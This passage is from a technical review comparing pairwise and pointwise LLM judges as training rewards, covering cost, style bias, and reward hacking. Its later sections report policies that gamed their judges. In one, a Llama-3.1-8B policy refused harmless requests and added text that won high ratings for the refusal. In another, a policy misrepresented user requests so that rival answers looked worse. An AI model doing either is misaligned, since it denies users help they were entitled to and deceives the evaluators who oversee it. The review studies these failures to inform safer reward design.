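With eight rollouts and an average of four rubric items, this takes 112 calls. Another version makes fewer calls by judging all the items for a pair in one call. The next table compares both versions with an ordinary round-robin and two pointwise methods: SAW, which adjusts the weights of rubric items during training, and DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards uninformative groups. The score is the average over four benchmarks.

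| Reward | Calls per group | Tokens per call | Total tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs, one rubric item per call | 112 | 2,321 | 2.00 billion | 63.02 |
| Pairs, all items in one call | 28 | 2,408 | 0.52 billion | 62.23 |
| Round-robin, one overall verdict | 28 | 2,676 | 0.58 billion | 61.79 |
| SAW, pointwise | 8 | 1,070 | 0.07 billion | 57.42 |
| DAPO, pointwise | 8 | 1,070 | 0.07 billion | 56.09 |

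At an illustrative price of one dollar per million tokens, judging would cost $2,000 for the first method, $580 for the round-robin and $70 for either pointwise method. Separate calls for each rubric item nearly quadruple the cost and add 0.79 points. That gain is small for the price, but it may be real, because the three comparative methods ranked in the same order with a second policy, Qwen2.5-7B.

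How much the round-robin's extra tokens improved results depends heavily on the benchmark. It used about eight times the tokens, and its lead over DAPO averaged 5.7 points across four benchmarks. Nearly all of that lead comes from AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, where an evaluator compares answers side by side. The round-robin led by 15.4 points on AlpacaEval and 6.5 on Arena-Hard, but it trailed by 0.5 on WildBench and led by only 1.4 on WritingBench, which both score each answer alone. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, it led by 30 points on AlpacaEval, while the two methods were within a point of each other on WildBench and WritingBench. The model that judged during training was also the evaluator on all four benchmarks.

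Shen and colleagues also ran a control that applied the same reward formula to pointwise scores on each rubric item. It averaged 57.86, compared with 63.02 for the pairwise version. The pairwise version led by 13.0 points on AlpacaEval and 4.3 on Arena-Hard, but by only 1.4 on WildBench and 1.9 on WritingBench, the two benchmarks where the evaluator scored answers alone.

A round-robin comparison took 2.5 times as many tokens as scoring a single answer. It should take less than twice as many, because it contains two answers but only one copy of the prompt and rubric. The judge's prompts call for only a short verdict, so the policies trained on comparisons most likely wrote longer answers, by at least a quarter on average. Longer answers also take longer to generate, both in training and whenever someone uses the finished model.

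### Reusing earlier judgments

A round-robin discards its verdicts after each update, even if training later returns to the same prompt. *RankBuffer* (2026) instead keeps a short list of anchors for each prompt, ordered from worst to best. The list starts with four answers from Nectar, a public dataset of ranked chatbot answers. When the policy writes eight new rollouts, the method works as follows:

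1. The judge reads the anchors and one rollout, and says where the rollout belongs in the order. These eight calls can run at once.
2. If several rollouts fall in the same interval, one listwise call ranks them.
3. A program joins the results into a full ranking and gives evenly spaced rewards.
4. The program updates the list. It adds the best rollout above the top anchor, the worst below the bottom one, and a middle rollout from any inner interval that holds three or more. It removes an inner anchor if no rollout has landed next to it for three passes through the data.

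Suppose one rollout falls between the second and third anchors, three between the third and fourth, and four above the fourth. Two listwise calls complete the ranking, for a total of 10 calls. The experiment averaged 9.2 calls.

The policy, Qwen3-8B, trained for four passes over 1,000 prompts. The table gives the judge's total use and the average score on the four benchmarks that Shen and colleagues used, though with a different evaluator.

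| Reward | Judge tokens | Judge calls | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, one score | 25.0 million | 31,374 | 53.06 |
| DAPO, one score | 24.1 million | 31,231 | 53.44 |
| GDPO, score per rubric item | 86.9 million | 144,236 | 48.63 |
| Stored anchors | 88.8 million | 36,861 | 57.27 |
| Seeded knockout, both orders | 154.9 million | 101,388 | 57.47 |
| Three knockouts | 157.3 million | 84,000 | 56.82 |
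| Round-robin | 200.8 million | 104,028 | 57.71 |

Stored anchors scored within half a point of the round-robin with 44% of its tokens. They required nearly as few judge calls as pointwise GRPO but 3.5 times its tokens, because each call includes the anchors. The four comparative rewards in the table scored within a point of one another, and single design changes moved scores by more than that. Freezing the anchor list after the first pass lowered the score by 2.3 points when the anchors came from Nectar, but raised it by 1.2 when they came from the policy's own early answers. The results therefore don't support a ranking of the comparative methods. Their lead of more than three points over the best pointwise method is more consistent, although AlpacaEval again contributes the largest share and the training judge again served as evaluator.

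Updating the anchors may matter more when the initial ones are weak. The same study also compared every rollout with seven fixed answers from Nectar. This took more than twice as many judge calls as the round-robin and scored 51.61, below plain pointwise GRPO. In the version with updated anchors, new rollouts increasingly displaced Nectar's answers at the top of the list, so the policy's answers had probably become better than the fixed ones.

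The savings require training to return to the same prompts, since a single pass over a large dataset leaves nothing to reuse. They also require short anchors. With six anchors as long as the rollouts, the judge would read 56 answers across the eight placement calls, as many as in a round-robin.

*RankBuffer* does not include an obvious alternative that would use fewer tokens, a single listwise call that ranks all eight rollouts. This would take about as many tokens as pointwise scoring. If its ranking matched the others, stored anchors would be unnecessary, at least for answers short enough to fit together in one prompt.

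### Equal spending on both formats

A fair test would give pairwise and pointwise judges the same number of calls or the same amount of text to read. A round-robin among eight rollouts takes 28 pairwise comparisons. With the same number of calls, a pointwise judge could score each rollout an average of 3.5 times. With the same amount of text, it could score each one about seven times, because the pairwise judge reads two answers per comparison, or 56 in total.

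Averaging that many scores would remove most of the random error but not a fixed bias. By the earlier threshold, the round-robin would then be the better choice only if a comparison were less noisy than a single score.

But repeated scores help only if they vary. Yang and colleagues, Shen and colleagues and *RankBuffer* all ran their judges at temperature zero or with deterministic decoding, so repeating a request would usually return the same score. To get different scores, a developer would have to sample at a higher temperature or vary the wording of the rubric.

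The same amount of computation could also run a stronger pointwise judge. Computation per token grows roughly with the number of parameters a model uses, so an 8-billion-parameter judge that reads 56 answers uses about as much as a 56-billion-parameter judge that reads eight. A judge's size can matter more than its format. In the tests by Whitehouse and colleagues, single scores from a 70-billion-parameter judge were right far more often on the correctness pairs than verdicts from an 8-billion-parameter judge. A round-robin would narrow the gap somewhat by pooling seven verdicts per rollout, and the gap may be smaller on creative writing.

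In *Reasoning over mathematical objects*, the 8-billion-parameter pointwise scorer processed eight answers per group, while the 1.7-billion-parameter pairwise judge processed 112, counting both orders of each pair. By a rough estimate, the scorer used a third of the computation. Training with the scorer worked about as well on creative writing and clearly worse on hard prompts.

None of the training studies discussed so far was designed to give scores and comparisons equal budgets. Two pairs of runs happen to have similar budgets, but they give conflicting results. In *RankBuffer*, GDPO used 86.9 million tokens and scored 48.63, while stored anchors used 88.8 million and scored 57.27. But GDPO also did worse than GRPO, which used less than a third as many tokens, so scoring each rubric item separately was a poor use of tokens. Averaging several overall scores might have worked better.

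The other pair comes from Yang and colleagues, whose GDPO judge processed nearly as many reports per query as their round-robin judge. Training with the round-robin judge gave better results after the first epoch, but the two were level after the second.

A proper experiment would train policies with averaged scores, with a round-robin and with single scores from a larger judge, using the same total compute for each. A different model would then evaluate the policies, both side by side and one answer at a time. If the standard deviation between runs were 3.1 points, as it was across the tournament settings of Yang and colleagues, the experiment would need about six runs per reward for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of five points, and about seventeen for a difference of three points.

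## Judge biases and reward hacking under each format

Extra judge calls average out random errors, but they don't remove a judge's preference for irrelevant features, such as a confident tone. The best evidence against pairwise judging is that it can amplify such preferences.

### Irrelevant style and flipped verdicts

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, had a language model rewrite answers in a more assertive, elaborate or flattering style to make them more appealing without changing their content. It was told not to correct mistakes or alter figures. Four open-weight judges then scored answers from 1 to 7 or compared them in pairs, with each pair shown in both orders and ties allowed.

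For each pair of MT-Bench answers, the researchers recorded which answer the judge preferred, then rewrote the other one and asked again. They counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer. The table averages the results over the three styles.

| Judge | Flips when scoring | Flips when comparing |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3% | 32.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.8% | 37.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.2% | 38.0% |
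| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.9% | 32.3% |

Pairwise comparison produced almost four times as many flips as pointwise scoring, and larger judges were not consistently more resistant. But an answer counts as "worse" in this test only because the judge had preferred the other one. Some of the original answers came from weak models such as Alpaca-13B, and a capable model's rewrite may have made them clearer as well as more assertive. Separating the two effects would require a neutral rewrite.

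A second dataset avoids this problem. It has 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting rules that a program can check, such as writing exactly three paragraphs. The judges had to consider only the formatting. When both answers followed every rule and one had an added style, the correct verdict was a tie. Pointwise scores tied on 85% to 93% of these pairs, while pairwise comparisons produced ties on 2% to 7%.

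This result makes scoring look somewhat better than it is. An answer that follows every rule already deserves a 7, the top score, so style cannot raise its score. The judges' scores were also probability-weighted averages, which are rarely exactly equal, so Tripathi and colleagues presumably rounded them before counting ties.

The most convincing test used answers that broke one, two or three of the rules. An assertive style could raise their scores because they started below the top of the scale. Without that style, both formats usually ranked them below an answer that followed every rule. When the rule-breaking answers were made assertive, pairwise judging became much less accurate, especially if they broke only one or two rules, while the accuracy of pointwise scoring barely changed.

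### Why a second answer can make style decisive

Part of the explanation may be that comparison is less noisy. Low noise is an advantage of comparison, but it also lets a fixed bias decide the winner more often. Suppose two answers are equally good, but the judge perceives the assertive one as half a point better. If the perceived difference has a noise of 1.4 points, as when a program subtracts two scores with a noise of one point each, the assertive answer wins 64% of the time. If direct comparison has a noise of only 0.5 points, the assertive answer wins 84% of the time.

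However, lower noise alone doesn't explain the results of the test with broken rules. Scoring put the better answer ahead, so quality outweighed style in the judges' scores. If comparison were only a less noisy version of the same judgment, it should have been right more often than scoring, but it was right less often. Seeing the second answer seems to have changed how much weight the judges gave to style.

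*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a job interview. An employer who sees two candidates together for an engineering post may choose the more fluent speaker over one with better technical skills, because a difference in fluency is easier to notice. But if both candidates speak equally well, seeing them together helps the employer concentrate on skill.

The results fit both halves of the analogy. The table gives accuracy on the 319 pairs of LLMBar-Adversarial, where the worse answer looks better on the surface, and on 358 ordinary chat pairs from RewardBench. The scores are probability-weighted averages.

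| Judge | Deceptive pairs, scoring | Deceptive pairs, comparing | Ordinary pairs, scoring | Ordinary pairs, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4% | 36.1% | 75.7% | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 91.9% | 96.1% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 88.6% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 90.2% | 93.9% |

Every judge was more accurate when scoring than when comparing on the deceptive pairs, and the reverse was true on the ordinary pairs. The gap on deceptive pairs ranged from 16 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 2 points for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o gap amounts to six pairs, which could easily be chance.

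When the judges chose the worse answer, they had often noticed its flaw. Jeong and colleagues read the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts and found that 64 correctly described what was wrong with the chosen answer. In one case, the user asked for an example of artificial intelligence. One answer described a robotic vacuum cleaner, and the other listed applications in medicine, finance and transport. When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared the two directly, it preferred the list for its breadth. When it first assessed each answer separately, it noted that the list did not give the single example requested, and chose the vacuum cleaner.

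The researchers turned this into a method in which the judge writes an assessment of each answer without seeing the other, then reads both answers and both assessments and picks a winner. Accuracy on the deceptive pairs rose from 36.1% to 54.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 68.0% to 78.1% for GPT-4o-mini. In a control, the judge wrote assessments in the same format but with both answers in view. Accuracy was then only 37.6% and 68.7%, so most of the benefit for these two models came from reading the answers separately. For GPT-4o, the two versions were equally accurate.

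Separate assessments would be practical in training because the judge can reuse each one across comparisons. For eight rollouts, they would add eight calls to the round-robin's 28, although the judge would also have more text to read in each comparison. However, on ordinary answers in MT-Bench, the method lowered accuracy by about three points for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4, and made almost no difference for the other two judges.

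A listwise judge has a related weakness. Tripathi and colleagues had Llama 3 judges rank answers A and B together with a third answer, then replaced the third answer and had them rank again. The order of A and B reversed in 7% to 17% of cases. Some of these reversals may be ordinary inconsistency. A pointwise judge scores each answer separately, so changing the third answer cannot affect how it orders A and B.

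### Whether newer judges have the same weakness

No one appears to have published a repeat of either experiment on text with judges released in 2026. Jeong and colleagues' results suggest that the problem shrinks as judges improve, but Tripathi and colleagues' results show no such trend with judge size. Tripathi and colleagues' judges gave no reasoning before their verdicts, so their flip rates may not apply to judges that reason.

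The closest later evidence on text is the test of 11 open-weight judges described earlier, which used the same deceptive pairs. Pointwise scoring again did better than pairwise comparison, but it lost that advantage when the judges were given a reference answer, so a fairly simple change to the prompt may remove the effect.

*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) reports a similar pattern in judges of recorded speech. In pairwise comparisons, the judges consistently preferred louder clips and richer content, but their pointwise scores often changed little. One judge gave clips almost the same score after the researchers added a second of silence at each end, but it chose the padded clip in only 7% of direct comparisons. Other judges showed mixed effects or many ties, so not all of them disliked the silence. Emotional delivery influenced judgments in both formats.

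Scores can also carry a large bias. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), five judge configurations evaluated pairs of stories, one from a model that reasons before writing and one from a model that doesn't. On average, each configuration's scores favoured the reasoning model in 87% to 99% of comparisons with a clear winner, while people gave it 58% of their votes. The researchers linked the judges' preference partly to surface style. The same evaluation method had agreed well with people on an earlier set of stories, so testing it on that set would have given a developer little warning of this bias.

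### One judge's scores converted to win rates

Tests on fixed answers show which features sway a judge, but a policy in training can also find and exaggerate those features. In *Pref-GRPO*, the drift toward dark images described earlier came from training on scores from UnifiedReward, a pointwise reward model. With HPSv2, another pointwise model, the images became oversaturated, and their quality collapsed after about 160 training steps.

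Wang, Li and colleagues then kept UnifiedReward as the judge and changed only the form of the reward. The judge still scored each image separately, but a program compared the scores within each group and used each image's win rate as its reward. This left the judge's ranking of the images unchanged, yet the images drifted towards darkness much less. The table also includes the run with a pairwise judge. It gives results on two benchmarks that test whether an image matches its prompt, and an aesthetic score from a separate model.

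| Reward | UniGenBench | GenEval | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 6.13 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 6.31 |
| Win rates from the same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 6.35 |
| Win rates from a pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 | 6.52 |

Both runs used the same judge, so the experiment isolates the effect of the reward's form on the drift. Converting the scores added 0.7 points on UniGenBench, while switching to the pairwise judge added another 5.1, so the results do not show that the form produced most of the benchmark improvement. The pairwise judge was also a different model, so the larger gain can't be attributed to comparison alone.

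Wang, Li and colleagues blame the drift on GRPO enlarging tiny gaps, but this can't fully explain the benefit of win rates, because GRPO rescales those too. A more likely reason is that win rates limit the effect of extreme scores.

Suppose seven ordinary rollouts have scores from 4 to 7 in steps of half a point, and an eighth exploits a flaw in the judge. The table gives the advantages when the eighth rollout scores 20 and when it scores 7.1, just above the best ordinary rollout.

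| Rollout | Scores, exploit earns 20 | Scores, exploit earns 7.1 | Win rates, either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 2.60 | 1.30 | 1.53 |
| Best ordinary | −0.06 | 1.21 | 1.09 |
| Worst ordinary | −0.68 | −1.58 | −1.53 |

When the exploit gets an extreme score, training on the scores strongly reinforces it and makes even the best ordinary rollout slightly less likely. Training on win rates gives the exploit a smaller advantage, and the policy still learns from the differences among the other seven rollouts. But win rates give the exploit the same advantage even when it barely beats the best ordinary rollout, so they can favor slight exploits more than scores do. In that case, the exploit's advantage exceeds that rollout's by 0.44, compared with 0.09 when training uses the scores.

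If UnifiedReward consistently prefers darker images, the darkest image in a group still wins every comparison, so training continues to favour darkness. The conversion to pairwise comparisons may have only slowed the drift toward darker images, and a longer run would be needed to tell.

Random errors in the verdicts are less dangerous. When the researchers reversed each of the pairwise judge's verdicts with 10% probability, the UniGenBench result fell only from 69.46 to 67.92. Such reversals change an image's expected win rate from w to 0.1 + 0.8w, and GRPO's normalization cancels both the added 0.1 and the factor of 0.8. The remaining noise does not favour any kind of image.

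### Hacking without enlarged score gaps

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, used pointwise Bradley-Terry reward models to train policies for clinical counselling and creative writing. They trained without the division by the standard deviation and still saw severe reward hacking, which suggests that the division is not the main cause. In both tasks, the reward model's score kept rising while the result on an external benchmark peaked and then fell, from 3.69 to 3.37 in counselling and from 58.9 to 54.8 in writing.

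About 60% of the policies' counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. A reward model that scores one story at a time can't detect this repetition across prompts, and neither can a pairwise judge, which compares two answers to the same prompt. If both stories contain "galactic", the word gives neither an advantage, so training stops rewarding the habit but does nothing to remove it.

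Dropping the division also leaves the reward unbounded. An answer that scores 12 points above the rest of its group then gets ten times the advantage of one that scores 1.2 points above. A win rate would cap this difference. Baldo and colleagues did not test win rates, so it is unknown whether the cap would have delayed the decline.

### Policies that deceive reasoning judges

Liu, Yu and colleagues studied both formats. They used a strong model, gpt-oss-120b, as the "gold-standard" judge. It labelled the data for training smaller judges, which then supplied the reward for the policies. The gold-standard judge also evaluated the trained policies, so a policy that scored well with its training judge but not with the gold-standard judge had hacked its reward.

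Every policy trained with a pointwise judge that gave a score without reasoning learned to hack its reward. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their training judge, but their scores from the gold-standard judge eventually collapsed. Using larger judges, up to 14 billion parameters, only delayed the collapse. Neither a penalty for moving far from the original policy nor rubrics written by the gold-standard judge prevented it.

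Policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters continued to improve according to the gold-standard judge. Their advantage over policies trained with judges that did not reason seems to come from the reasoning judges having learned from the gold-standard judge's own reasoning, since reasoning judges trained without it led to much the same hacking as judges that did not reason. The judges' accuracy on fixed answers does not explain the advantage, because the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold-standard judge slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge did (87.8 against 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement).

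The high marks were misleading. In the best-known case, a Llama-3.1-8B policy had learned to decline harmless requests and add text that led the judge to rate the refusal highly. Liu, Yu and colleagues found this strategy in all of the more than 100 outputs they inspected. It still worked on the gold-standard judge after they added specific warnings to the judge's prompt. It also worked on GPT-4.1, which evaluates Arena-Hard responses by comparing them in pairs. The policy scored 89.6% on that benchmark's creative writing prompts, ahead of much stronger models.

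This changes how to interpret the difference between the judges. Policies trained with and without a reasoning judge both found tricks that fooled their training judge. The tricks found with a reasoning judge also fooled the gold-standard judge, so that policy looked successful by the study's own measure.

The pairwise experiment was smaller because training took about six times as long on the same hardware. It used judges with 8 billion parameters and one policy, Llama-3.1-8B, and rewarded each answer by its win rate within its group. Training with the non-reasoning judge again led to severe hacking, and training with the reasoning judge again produced deceptive text that the gold-standard judge rated highly. The two judges had agreed with the gold-standard judge on 90.0% and 94.8% of test pairs, respectively, so high accuracy on ordinary answers did not prevent hacking with either judge.

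The policy's deception also adapted to pairwise comparison. Besides praising itself, its output misrepresented the user's request in a way that favoured its own answer and made the other look deficient. This can also mislead a pointwise judge, but there it affects only one answer's score, while in a comparison it can also lower the judge's assessment of the other answer.

On Arena-Hard, the policy trained by comparison scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts. The policy trained on pointwise scores reached 39.1% on hard prompts. The pairwise judge was twice the size of the pointwise judge, so the gap can't be attributed to format alone. Still, the result adds to the earlier concern that side-by-side benchmarks favour policies trained by comparison.

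### What a bounded reward can limit

These results point to two separate problems. First, an answer can earn an extreme score. A win rate limits this, and the *Pref-GRPO* experiment suggests that the limit helps. Second, the judge can rank the wrong answer higher. No way of converting its verdicts into rewards can fix this, and pairwise comparison sometimes makes it more common.

A bounded scale does not by itself prevent reward hacking. In the study by Liu, Yu and colleagues, pointwise scores were capped at 9 and win rates at 1, yet policies hacked both. GRPO reinforces answers that score higher than the rest of their group, and an answer that fools the judge can do so within these bounds.

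How much a bias for style affects training also depends on how finely the judge scores. Take eight equally good rollouts, of which four are assertive, and a judge that perceives the assertive ones as 0.2 points better:

- If the judge prints whole numbers, all eight may score 6. The advantages are then zero, and training ignores the style.
- If training uses expected scores, the assertive rollouts might get 6.2 and the others 6.0. GRPO turns these into advantages of 1 and −1.
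- If a pairwise judge always prefers the assertive rollout and otherwise declares a tie, the win rates are 0.79 and 0.21, which also give advantages of 1 and −1.

Scoring therefore resists small biases partly because the scores are coarse, which also hides small differences in quality. A developer who makes the scores finer to recover those differences may lose some of this protection. In the tests with broken rules, the judges also gave less weight to style when they read each answer alone, which suggests a further advantage for scoring, but those tests did not involve training.

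A penalty can help when a known trick fools a pairwise judge, especially if the reward is bounded. Baldo and colleagues had a second language model look for suspicious habits in the rollouts every five steps and write a penalty for each one. A judge then subtracted half a point from the reward for every habit an answer showed. The final benchmark results rose from 3.37 to 3.80 in counselling and from 54.8 to 60.5 in creative writing. With an unbounded score, a policy may find an exploit that raises the score by more than the penalty lowers it. Win rates never exceed 1, so subtracting more than 1 from a rollout caught using a trick guarantees that it scores below every unpenalized rollout.
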